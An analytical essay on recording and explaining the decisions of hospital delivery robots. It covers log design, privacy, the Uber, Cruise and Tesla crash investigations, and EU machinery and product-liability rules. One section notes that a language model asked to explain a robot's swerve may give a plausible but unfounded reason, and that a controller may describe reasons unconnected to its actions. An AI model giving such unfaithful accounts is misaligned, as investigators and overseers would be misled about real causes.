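Temel estimates that recording a robot's reasons, at 2 to 5 kilobytes a decision, would take 70 to 175 MB an hour, which is 10 to 24 times as much as the hospital's plain command records. For a fleet of 100,000 robots, six months of these records would exceed 30 petabytes. Temel suggests keeping full detail for 24 hours, and after that only for flagged decisions, with summaries of the rest. This is a sensible way to save space, but like every trigger, flagging can miss decisions that matter later. If a visitor complains on Wednesday about a decision that wasn't flagged on Monday, only a summary of it will remain.

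Li's system addresses the same need by recording changes to the robot's model of the world. Each object in the model has a confidence score and can have a link to the observation behind it. Investigators can replay the changes in sequence to recover the information the software had at a given moment. In all 103 recordings, the replay ended in exactly the right state. A replay would show whether the drip stand was in the model when the planner turned left, though not why it turned.

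Few nurses or visitors could read any of these logs. *HEXAR* (2026) adds a set of small explaining programs to a robot, each covering one or more parts such as navigation, and a selector that passes each question to the right ones. The paper tries this on a home-assistance robot. It notes that an explanation can be no better than the detail the robot makes available, and gives this as a reason to log key events continuously. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) cites work by González-Santamarta and colleagues that uses language models, a more general tool, to analyse a robot's log files and explain its behaviour. The survey suggests that people may find it natural to ask follow-up questions.

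If the log is encrypted to protect patients, it has to be decrypted before a language model can explain it, so the hospital must decide who holds the key and where the model runs. Sending a decrypted log to an outside company's model would undo much of the protection, so a smaller model on the hospital's own computers may be preferable even if its explanations are clumsier. The model might misread "requested" as "executed", so its explanation should list the log entries it relies on for people to check, and those original entries have to remain the evidence.

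### Movements without a readable reason

TRACE depends entirely on software whose decisions have distinct reasons that can be logged. A planner that compares two routes provides them, since it computes a cost for each. A vision-language-action model has no such reasons to log, because it turns a camera image into movement through a great many multiplications, none of which corresponds to "because of the drip stand".

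Explanations are still easy to produce. Suppose a learned controller swerves left in the corridor, and someone asks a language model why. The log shows a drip stand on the right, so the language model answers that the robot was avoiding it. The real cause may have been a bright reflection on the floor, just as the classifier of wolves and huskies responded to snow. The language model inferred a plausible reason from the log, and it might give the same answer whatever had happened inside the controller. Asking the controller to describe its own reasons doesn't solve this, because it may generate the description separately from the movement.

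Engineers also try to look inside a model by measuring its attention, the weight it gives to each part of an image. Temel cites a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace which found that these weights often don't reflect what caused the output. Temel argues that for safety, an unreliable explanation may be worse than none. I think that is right for accident investigation, because a hospital that believes the drip-stand explanation will move the drip stands even if they didn't cause the accident.

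A better method is to rerun the decision. If the log holds the camera images, the instruction, the exact version of the model and any random numbers it used, engineers can feed in the same input and confirm that the model still swerves. They can then edit the reflection out of the image and run the model again. If the swerve disappears, the reflection contributed to it. If it disappears only when they remove the drip stand, the first explanation was correct. This tests the controller directly instead of relying on someone's account of it, although an edited image may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

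A safety filter on the model's output still gives the hospital a partly readable record. When the filter reduces a requested speed of 1.0 m/s to 0.6 m/s, the log can show the exact rule and distance that led to the reduction, though not why the model chose 1.0 m/s. This is another reason to record requested and executed commands separately. The "reason" field should make clear which kind of reason it contains, and for the learned model's choice an honest entry would be "none available".

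### Patients and staff in the log

Rerunning a decision requires camera images, and images from a hospital corridor show patients in gowns. The World Economic Forum's article describes an ethical black box as recording everything the robot acts on, which may include voices, images and even brainwaves. The draft standard has fields for sound clips and camera frames. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) raises the question of what safeguards protect the patient data that medical robots collect and transmit. That question is pressing even for a robot that only carries linen, if it stores 18 GB of video a shift.

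Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more data than a purpose needs, applies to robots' logs much as it does to other software. They also want robots to be traceable and auditable. These aims are hard to reconcile because nobody knows before an accident which data the investigation will need.

The hospital can partly reconcile the need for evidence with bystanders' privacy by keeping command records longer than video. The command records needed to answer most questions about control are small and reveal little about bystanders. An entry such as "obstacle at 1.1 m" could refer to any person or to a bed. Video is large and intrusive, and matters mainly when the sensors may have missed something. The hospital can therefore keep command records for as long as the law allows and its investigators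 need, and delete video within a day or so unless a person or an automatic trigger saves it. Blurring faces before storage would protect patients further, but engineers could then no longer rerun a decision on the exact image the controller received.

Cryptography can also limit how much of the log the hospital has to disclose. If the software arranges the fingerprints in a branching structure called a Merkle tree, the hospital can prove that one entry belongs to the original log without showing the rest. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's length. For one of the 576,000 command records in a shift, the proof takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. An injured visitor's lawyer could get the relevant minute and confirm that it was genuine without learning where the robot went for the rest of the day.

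Staff have a different complaint, because the log is mostly about them. It records how long each supervisor took to answer, how often the filter had to correct them, and when a nurse left a robot waiting outside the ward. A manager could easily turn this into a ranking, which would be unpleasant and would also spoil the evidence. Supervisors who know the hospital scores their response times will press "accept" before looking at the picture, and the times around a handover will no longer show whether anyone was paying attention.

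Withholding logs protects staff but prevents outsiders from checking them. The coal-mine researchers kept their raw logs private, partly because the logs record operators' actions, and offer only anonymised extracts to qualified researchers under an agreement. That is reasonable for a research project, but a visitor injured by a robot in a hospital could hardly accept the same restrictions.

As a compromise, the sample entry identifies the operator as S-17 and not by name. The list that links codes to names can stay in a separate file that is opened only after an incident and only when two people agree, perhaps the head of logistics and a staff representative. On a night with one supervisor on duty, everyone will know who S-17 is anyway, so the hospital also needs a written rule that it won't use the log for performance reviews. The hospital should record every search of the log so that this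 rule can be enforced.

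## What have logs settled after real accidents?

Investigators have learned much of what happened in several serious accidents from logs. Logs have been less useful for working out who could have prevented an accident, and they can't show who should be held responsible. The most detailed public evidence comes from cars, which move much faster than delivery robots but raise the same question of how a person and software divided control.

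### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's log to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

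| Time before impact | Speed | What the software registered | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Car carried on |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | An unknown, stationary object | Car carried on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes an unknown object | Car carried on |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | A bicycle, not in the car's path | Car carried on |
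| 1.5 s | 44 mph | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Software planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The same bicycle | Alert sounded and software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | – | Vasquez took the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they often encountered people crossing this way.

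Uber added the one-second pause deliberately because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It didn't alert the operator when the pause began. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash, the car slowed only gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

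Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Under that limit, a rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking without the pause would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, braking without the pause would have reduced it to about 23 mph. By this estimate, the limit mattered more than the pause, although the pause attracted most of the attention.

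Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever it took over the driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to choose between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found on a track that the standard car either missed a dummy with a bicycle or hit it much more slowly.

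### What the car's log left out

The driving log showed that Vasquez reacted 0.02 seconds before impact, but investigators needed three other records to find out why she reacted so late.

A camera facing into the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her last look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. The camera didn't capture what was down there. She told the NTSB that she had been using the tablet through which operators reported problems, but its log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. A streaming company's records showed that her personal phone had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) identifies it as the talent show *The Voice*.

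Together these records make a strong case that she was distracted, though none is conclusive alone. A streaming record, for example, shows that a phone was playing a programme but not whether anybody was watching. Luckily, the tablet kept a log. Without it, her explanation would have been hard to refute, and an operator who really had been doing paperwork for the company would have struggled to prove it.

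The video of the road misled people for a different reason. The recording was genuine, but the camera was worse than a human eye at seeing in the dark. In the video, Herzberg seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before impact. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said it would have been difficult to avoid in any mode, autonomous or human-driven, because of how she came out of the shadows. But investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better than the video suggested, and a police officer driving the same car could make out a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres). The police eventually called the crash "entirely avoidable". Sheila Polk, the Arizona prosecutor who reviewed the case against Uber, also concluded that the video probably didn't show events accurately. In a letter returning the case to a colleague,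 she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen (Polk, 2019). A hospital reviewing footage from a robot's camera could make the opposite mistake and overestimate what the supervisor saw, since a wide-angle lens may show a foot that was never visible on the supervisor's screen.

Having the evidence also mattered less than being able to read it. The police had the car and its memory card within hours, but the driving software was proprietary. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, told Wired that everyone therefore needed Uber to share its findings. At a meeting three days after the crash, which Vasquez did not attend, Uber's representatives told police and federal investigators that the system had recognised Herzberg but had done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job.

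The NTSB could check Uber's data against only one independent source, Volvo's own recorders, which had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data. Their record of the car's movement matched Uber's. The NTSB couldn't use them to confirm how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, because only Uber's system had recorded that. Uber's data was damning for Uber, which is a good reason to believe it, but in another accident the data may favor the company that recorded it, and investigators would not have that reason to trust it.

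### Who could have stopped it?

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends investigating robot accidents with why-because analysis, which includes asking whether the accident would still have happened without a given factor. Investigators draw a graph with the accident at the top and work downwards, linking each event to the things without which it wouldn't have occurred. The graph includes things that should have happened but didn't, such as an alarm that didn't sound.

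In Tempe, several factors pass the test. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid her or at least reduce the impact. The Volvo's factory brakes would probably have prevented the collision too. A second operator might have helped. Uber had used two people in each car until about five months before the crash, when it gave both jobs to one person. According to Wired, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash, urging them to put the second person back.

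The log records the speeds and distances needed to test the brakes, but it can't show what a second operator would have done or settle what to expect of Vasquez. The NTSB compared her with an attentive person, yet its report also says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, argues that the agency's conclusion about Vasquez therefore contradicts its own analysis. A law journal post, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, also asks whether it was reasonable to expect her, or anyone else, to respond instantly.

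Nobody could have responded to the alert in time, because it came a fifth of a second before impact. But Uber had told the safety driver to watch the road, which is possible for a few seconds but much harder for a whole shift. The contradiction is smaller than Visual Expert suggests, because people generally become less vigilant when a machine rarely fails, but a particular person could still have been able to look up. Logs don't show how much allowance to make for the general tendency, which is the difficult question.

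### Who answered for it?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight, as contributing factors. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. This lets witnesses speak more freely, but headline writers tend to treat a probable cause as a finding of blame.

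In March 2019, Polk wrote in a one-page letter that there was no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part, but gave no reasons. Prosecutors did charge the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023) reports that she eventually pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within ten days of the accident, later settled with her parents and son, and closed its Arizona test programme.

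### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Investigators had to work out what the data from the Tempe accident meant. The company involved in the San Francisco accident left the most important fact out of its report, which was the main difficulty in that case.

On 2 October 2023, a driver who then fled the scene hit a woman as she crossed on a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to prosecutors (Local News Matters, 2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped, but it didn't detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

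The car was right to stop, and pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but this time a person was under the car. The hospital robot could do something similar if it stopped on a visitor's foot, lost track of the foot, and then moved aside to clear the corridor. Its log might accurately record the contact, the stop and the move, but show no person there during the move. An investigator would need camera footage, a motor-current reading that showed unusual resistance, or the visitor's account to find out that the foot was still there.

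Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, but its report omitted the dragging. According to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, a verbal summary also omitted it, and NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced a criminal charge in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise admitted providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

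Cruise avoided a trial through a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put the charge on hold while the company keeps to certain terms (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise also had to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* notes that officials gave Cruise credit for promptly investigating itself and offering to cooperate after the false report.

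These penalties were for how Cruise reported the accident, and they didn't settle whether Cruise should have designed a car that could check underneath itself or whether any particular engineer or manager should have foreseen the problem.

A more secure log would not have helped much here. Hash chains and signatures can show that nobody has changed an entry, but the regulator was reading the company's description of the crash, which could leave out six metres of movement without anyone altering the log. The hospital's robot manufacturer could likewise report that "the robot made contact with a visitor and stopped", which could be true but omit what happened next. The hospital should get the original records of the whole incident, until someone freed the visitor, and not just a summary of the first impact.

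### Benavides v. Tesla

In the third case, the driver was legally in charge of the car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside a parked SUV.

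In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the award as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

Tesla's defence rested partly on the fact that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. A log can establish this very well, and it may be decisive when the question is whether the software was controlling the speed. But the jury had a broader question to answer. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that the name "Autopilot" misled people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. An accelerator reading can't show what a driver believed the car would do,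 or whether the manufacturer had encouraged that belief.

The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from just before the crash, which a forensic expert they had hired recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data was there. Whichever explanation is right, the families needed a specialist to get at the evidence, and not every injured person can pay for one. The party that controls the evidence may say it doesn't exist when it does, which is a more ordinary danger than a forged log.

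Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) covered the company's first attempt to overturn the result. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, and Tesla's appeal is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and insurance, technology and other business groups have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment against Tesla. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* objects in particular to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase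 Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would reduce Tesla's bill to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The appeals court could overturn the verdict without anyone having learned anything new about the crash. The figure of 33 per cent was the jury's judgement rather than a measurement, and a different jury could accept every entry in the log and choose 10 or 60 per cent.

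### Robots that aren't cars

Evidence about other robots is much patchier. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues searched a US workplace-safety database with records going back to 1984 and found 43 accidents under the keyword "robot", 29 of them fatal. They knew about a security robot that had bruised a child's leg in a shopping centre only because a national newspaper reported it. They also pointed out that social robots, which work among people in places such as homes, shops and hospitals, had no equivalent of an air accident investigation agency, so someone hurt by one might have nobody to call except its manufacturer.

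In a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines, only about a fifth happened during undisturbed automatic running, and many happened while someone was dealing with a fault. The study is old and covers factory machines, but it suggests that a hospital should be wary of any robot that stops logging in maintenance mode, because a technician working on an open robot is in more danger than a visitor walking past a closed one.

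The RoboTIPS project, which produced the draft standard for ethical black boxes, tried to get better evidence by staging accidents. It planned one each with an assisted-living robot, a toy or educational robot, and an autonomous vehicle. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for the first. An actor plays an 85-year-old woman who has fallen in her flat. Someone with no background in robotics plays the neighbour who finds her, and a real healthcare professional plays the paramedic. Both know they are in a role-play about robots in the home, but the neighbour does not know about the accident beforehand. The paramedic responds as if to a normal emergency call. Both then write down what they noticed. Outside investigators receive their statements and the robot's data, and have a day to work out what happened and why.

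Surprising the neighbour is a good part of the design, because people don't expect to come across real accidents either. The procedure also tests whether people notice what the robot is doing while they are busy helping someone.

Winfield and colleagues worked through a fictional version of the same accident to show what a recorder might add. The injured woman, Rose, remembers slipping off a chair but not where the robot was. Her neighbour didn't notice the robot, and the paramedic remembers it wandering aimlessly. The investigators learn from the robot's data that it kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub, including at the time of the fall. Some of its sensor data was also wrong, and it had been asking aloud for help with the connection. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but did fail to raise the alarm.

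The witnesses still supply an essential part of the explanation. A cleaner mentions that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant every week, which has almost certainly damaged its sensors. The log could record the bad sensor readings, but not that she was following the retirement complex's cleaning rules. The researchers invented both the accident and the evidence, so the example can't show how well the method works. It does show why investigators shouldn't read the log first and treat the interviews as unimportant.

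The project has also tried the method with real people and machines, in a mock exoskeleton accident. One group of volunteers acted out the accident, and another investigated it using interviews and recorded data. The investigators had doubts when the muscle-sensor readings were missing, which is modest but believable evidence that the data helps. A stronger test would give the same accident to two groups of investigators, only one of which had the log, and compare their answers with what the organisers knew had happened. Someone would still have to interpret the data, as Grieman acknowledges on the project's behalf in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*.

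### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish borrowed the term to describe a pattern she found in accidents with automated systems. In a "moral crumple zone", as Winfield and colleagues report her argument, the people operating a machine take the blame for failures they could only partly control, which protects the reputation of the system and its maker.

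The Uber case fits this description fairly well. Vasquez was convicted of endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charge, even though it had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, removed the second operator and rarely checked its videos. According to Wired, press coverage also shifted from Uber to Vasquez once the police released the streaming records.

The pattern doesn't hold for Cruise, which had no one in the driver's seat to blame and paid the fines itself. It fits Benavides only in part, because McGee was driving his own car and the jury made the manufacturer pay a great deal of money, even though it gave him the larger share of responsibility. Three well-known American cases are too few to establish how often operators take the blame for machines. They suggest that whether operators do depends on whether there is one to blame and whether the case goes to criminal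 or civil court. A criminal conviction usually requires a person with a guilty state of mind, while a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage.

Logs may make the problem worse. Uber's car recorded Vasquez's eyes, hands and tablet in great detail, but it did not record the company's decision that one operator was enough. The NTSB learned about that decision, and about the company's weak oversight, from interviews and documents. An investigator who relies only on the robot's log will therefore have strong evidence against the operator but hardly any against the people who designed the operator's job.

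### But some operators do neglect their duty

Operators can also be at fault. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered people stepping into the road. She knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel, and she drove past a poster about the ban as she left the garage that night. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. Uber hadn't forced her to look away, and she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake.

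Some of her colleagues judged her harshly. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photograph from a moving test car, told Wired that what she did was "going above and beyond not doing your job". Many of the operators interviewed took pride in helping to prevent crashes. It would insult those who kept their eyes on the road to say that no operator could really have been responsible.

This is a good reply to the claim that Vasquez was blameless, but it doesn't excuse Uber, because the operator's share of responsibility needn't reduce the company's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, although it seldom checked. It therefore knew that trained people who understood the rule were breaking it, and still had no other reliable protection for pedestrians if the software failed. Beltran thought he wouldn't have taken his photograph if a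 second person had been in the car.

Vasquez's case also differs from the accident with the visitor's foot in the hospital corridor. She had the authority to stop the car and was able to do so as long as she was looking. The hospital supervisor was looking at a camera picture that didn't show the floor beside the wheels, and believed that the robot would slow down by itself. A log might record both accidents as "operator in charge, no braking before contact", even though Vasquez neglected her duty and the supervisor never had the means to carry it out.

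### What can a log prove about blame?

For the accident with the visitor's foot, a good log would answer some parts of each question and leave others open.

| Question | What the log can show | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The supervisor was steering, the slowdown zone was off, and the robot didn't brake | Where the foot was, since no sensor registered it |
| Who could have prevented it? | What was on the supervisor's screen, for how long, and which safety functions were available | Whether the supervisor knew about joystick mode, and whether a different design would have worked |
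| Who ought to answer for it? | Who was logged in, and who had approved the settings | What each person had agreed to do, and whether it was fair to ask it of them |

Engineers can often fill in part of the middle row by experiment. They could place a dummy foot beside the bed, replay the supervisor's commands with the slowdown zone switched on, and see whether the robot stops in time. If it does, the engineers who made joystick mode switch off the zone could have prevented the injury. If the scanner can't detect a foot at that height, the slowdown zone would have made no difference, and the hospital should ask why anyone approved the robot for a busy ward.

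For the bottom row, the hospital should keep a dated note of who decided to have one supervisor watch eight robots, who accepted the limits of joystick mode, and what warnings they had received. It should store this note as carefully as the robot's data. Otherwise, an investigator will know to the millisecond when the supervisor let go of the joystick but will have to rely on people's memories to find out who decided that the slowdown zone should switch off.

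## What does the law require?

From 20 January 2027, European Union law will restrict what a remote supervisor can make a mobile robot do, and the robot will have to keep protecting people whatever the supervisor orders. The rules on records are weaker. Manufacturers must keep a history of a robot's safety software, but for a robot like the hospital's they probably don't have to log who was steering. An injured visitor has no right under these rules to see any of these records.

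The main law is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces a 2006 directive and covers most machines with powered moving parts, but not cars, weapons or machines built specially for the police or armed forces. Its third annex lists the health and safety requirements a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine.

### What may a remote supervisor do?

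Annex III distinguishes a supervisor from a driver. A supervisor watches over "autonomous mobile machinery", which performs all its essential safety functions without constant attention from an operator. A driver is responsible for a machine's movement and may ride on it, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. The person at the hospital's desk is therefore a supervisor for most of the shift and becomes a driver when they pick up the joystick.

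Under Section 3.2.4 of the annex, the only remote actions a supervisor may take are stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may take these actions only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The machine must also give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing, and raise an alert when something dangerous or unforeseen requires a person's intervention.

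A supervisor is clearly allowed to stop the delivery robot or send it to a parking bay. Remote assistance is harder to classify. A supervisor who marks the gap beside a bed as wide enough is not stopping the robot, and is not clearly sending it to a "safe position" either. The manufacturer could argue that the supervisor has merely restarted a robot that still does its own driving and can reject the advice. That reading seems sensible, since the alternative would push supervisors to drive the robot by joystick instead, but the text is unclear on this point. A harmonised standard, which is a technical standard recognised by the EU, may clarify it. If a manufacturer follows such a standard, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

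The same section forbids the machine to operate when the supervisory function is not active. The Machinery Regulation defines that function as occasional remote surveillance through a device that receives alerts and sends limited orders. If the day supervisor logs out four minutes before the evening supervisor logs in, a manufacturer could claim that the function is still active because the device is still on. A hospital that cares about the purpose of the rule would have the software park the robots when nobody has accepted responsibility for them.

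If the radio link is lost, the robot must, on a strict reading, stop as soon as the supervisory function fails, even if it is halfway into a lift. But section 1.2.6 requires that a network failure not lead to a hazardous situation, such as a robot stuck in a lift door during an emergency. Finishing the manoeuvre and parking in the next bay would comply with both rules better than stopping immediately, though a cautious manufacturer may want a standard that confirms this.

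### Who has the last word?

For an autonomous mobile machine, section 3.3 requires the control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor orders an action remotely. If the supervisor tells the robot to start while a child is standing in front of it, the robot must still protect the child. The hospital's authority table matches this requirement, since it allows nobody to override a stop while a person is in the way.

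A driver's joystick commands may not count as orders through the supervisory function, in which case other requirements apply. Section 3.2.1 requires enough visibility for the driver to operate the machine in complete safety for the people around it, with extra devices if a direct view is inadequate. Section 3.3.3 requires a remotely controlled machine to stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a time the manufacturer chooses.

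Some machines need a mode in which a protective device is off. Section 1.2.5 permits this if selecting the mode does four things at once:

- disables every other control mode;
- allows hazardous movements only while someone keeps acting on the control;
- allows them only in reduced-risk conditions;
- prevents anyone from triggering a hazardous movement by acting on the machine's sensors.

If a manufacturer can't meet all four conditions, it has to provide other measures that keep the area safe. The hospital's proposed override for false detections uses a button that must be held down, capped force and a speed of 0.25 m/s. It fits the second and third conditions well, but it would have to be a driving mode because a supervisor may act remotely only while the protective devices are operational.

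The joystick mode that injured the visitor's foot would have trouble complying whether it was classed as a supervisor's command or a driver's mode. As a supervisor's command, it would break the rule that protective devices must be working. As a driver's mode, it gave the driver a camera view that left out the floor beside the wheels, and it switched off the slowdown zone with no sign of the safeguards in section 1.2.5. The manufacturer could not fix these faults by adding a warning to the manual, because Annex III puts warnings and training last, after safe design and protective measures.

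### How many robots may one person watch?

The Machinery Regulation sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor and no response time. It does require a complete and accurate view, which could limit that number indirectly, since eight small pictures on one screen may not give such a view of any robot.

Under section 1.1.6 on ergonomics, the manufacturer must reduce an operator's fatigue and psychological stress as far as possible, taking into account principles that include avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A robot that depends on someone watching camera feeds all day fits poorly with this principle, given how bad people are at watching for rare failures. Under the same section, designers should, where relevant, make machines with "self-evolving behaviour" communicate to operators what they are going to do and why.

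These duties fall on the manufacturer, which may not know how few people the hospital assigns to its desk. Article 5 lets EU countries add their own rules to protect people while machines are in use, as long as the rules don't require incompatible changes to the machine. EU workplace law also requires employers to train staff to use their equipment, but neither provision establishes whether eight is too many.

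### What the manufacturer must record

Section 1.1.9 requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to provide that information at any time. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. For example, if a technician shrinks a robot's stop zone, the robot should keep a record of the change.

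Section 1.2.1 also requires a tracing log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded since the robot went on sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. "Intervention" is not defined, but because it appears beside the rules on software, it most naturally means altering the machine rather than a supervisor pressing stop. On that reading, the requirement clearly covers only the software version among the eleven fields in the sample log entry for robot 5, and does not clearly cover fields such as the operator, the control mode or the requested speed.

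The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers of safety systems with self-evolving behaviour to enable the recording of data about the systems' safety-related decisions and to have the data kept for one year after collection. A person-detector that keeps learning while in use would qualify. A detector that the manufacturer trained and then froze might not, because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". This gap is unfortunate because the decisions of a frozen neural network are just as hard to explain after an accident as those of one that is still learning.

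The stated purpose of both retention duties is "exclusively" to show that the machine conforms to Annex III when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The visitor, the visitor's lawyer and a staff safety representative can't make such a request, but they can complain to the authority and hope that it investigates. It would then check whether the robot met the requirements, and a robot may meet all of them and still injure someone because a badly trained supervisor was driving it.

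One merit of the restriction is that it gives supervisors an argument against a manager who wants to use the records to rank them. But it would be perverse if a manufacturer could also use it to keep existing evidence from a court. The better reading is that it limits the purposes for which the law requires the manufacturer to keep the record, and does not exempt anyone from a court order. No court has been able to rule on this yet because the requirements don't apply until January.

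### How an injured person can get the evidence

The visitor's most promising route is the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It lets people claim compensation from manufacturers and some other businesses in the supply chain without proving negligence. *Physical AI*, a guide to the rules for robots by the law firm CMS, lists 9 December 2026 as the deadline for EU countries to write the directive into national law. The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after that date, and software counts as a product.

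Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way. This would have helped in Tempe, where the police held the car's memory card but couldn't read it.

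Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence as ordered. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

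The visitor could use these two articles together in a claim over the foot injury. A hospital record and a witness who saw the robot moving should make the claim plausible. The court then orders the manufacturer to hand over the log and the design documents for joystick mode. If the manufacturer refuses, the visitor no longer has to prove the defect. If it complies, the documents show that joystick mode switched off the slowdown zone and that the camera did not cover the floor. The visitor can then argue that the robot violated Annex III, which also leads to the presumption of a defect.

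If the robot never recorded the requested speed, the manufacturer has no record of it to disclose, and the presumption for non-disclosure doesn't clearly apply. The directive partly addresses this. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely, though the defendant can rebut this presumption too. Even so, a manufacturer that logs very little may be in a better legal position than one that logs everything and loses a motion to keep the logs private.

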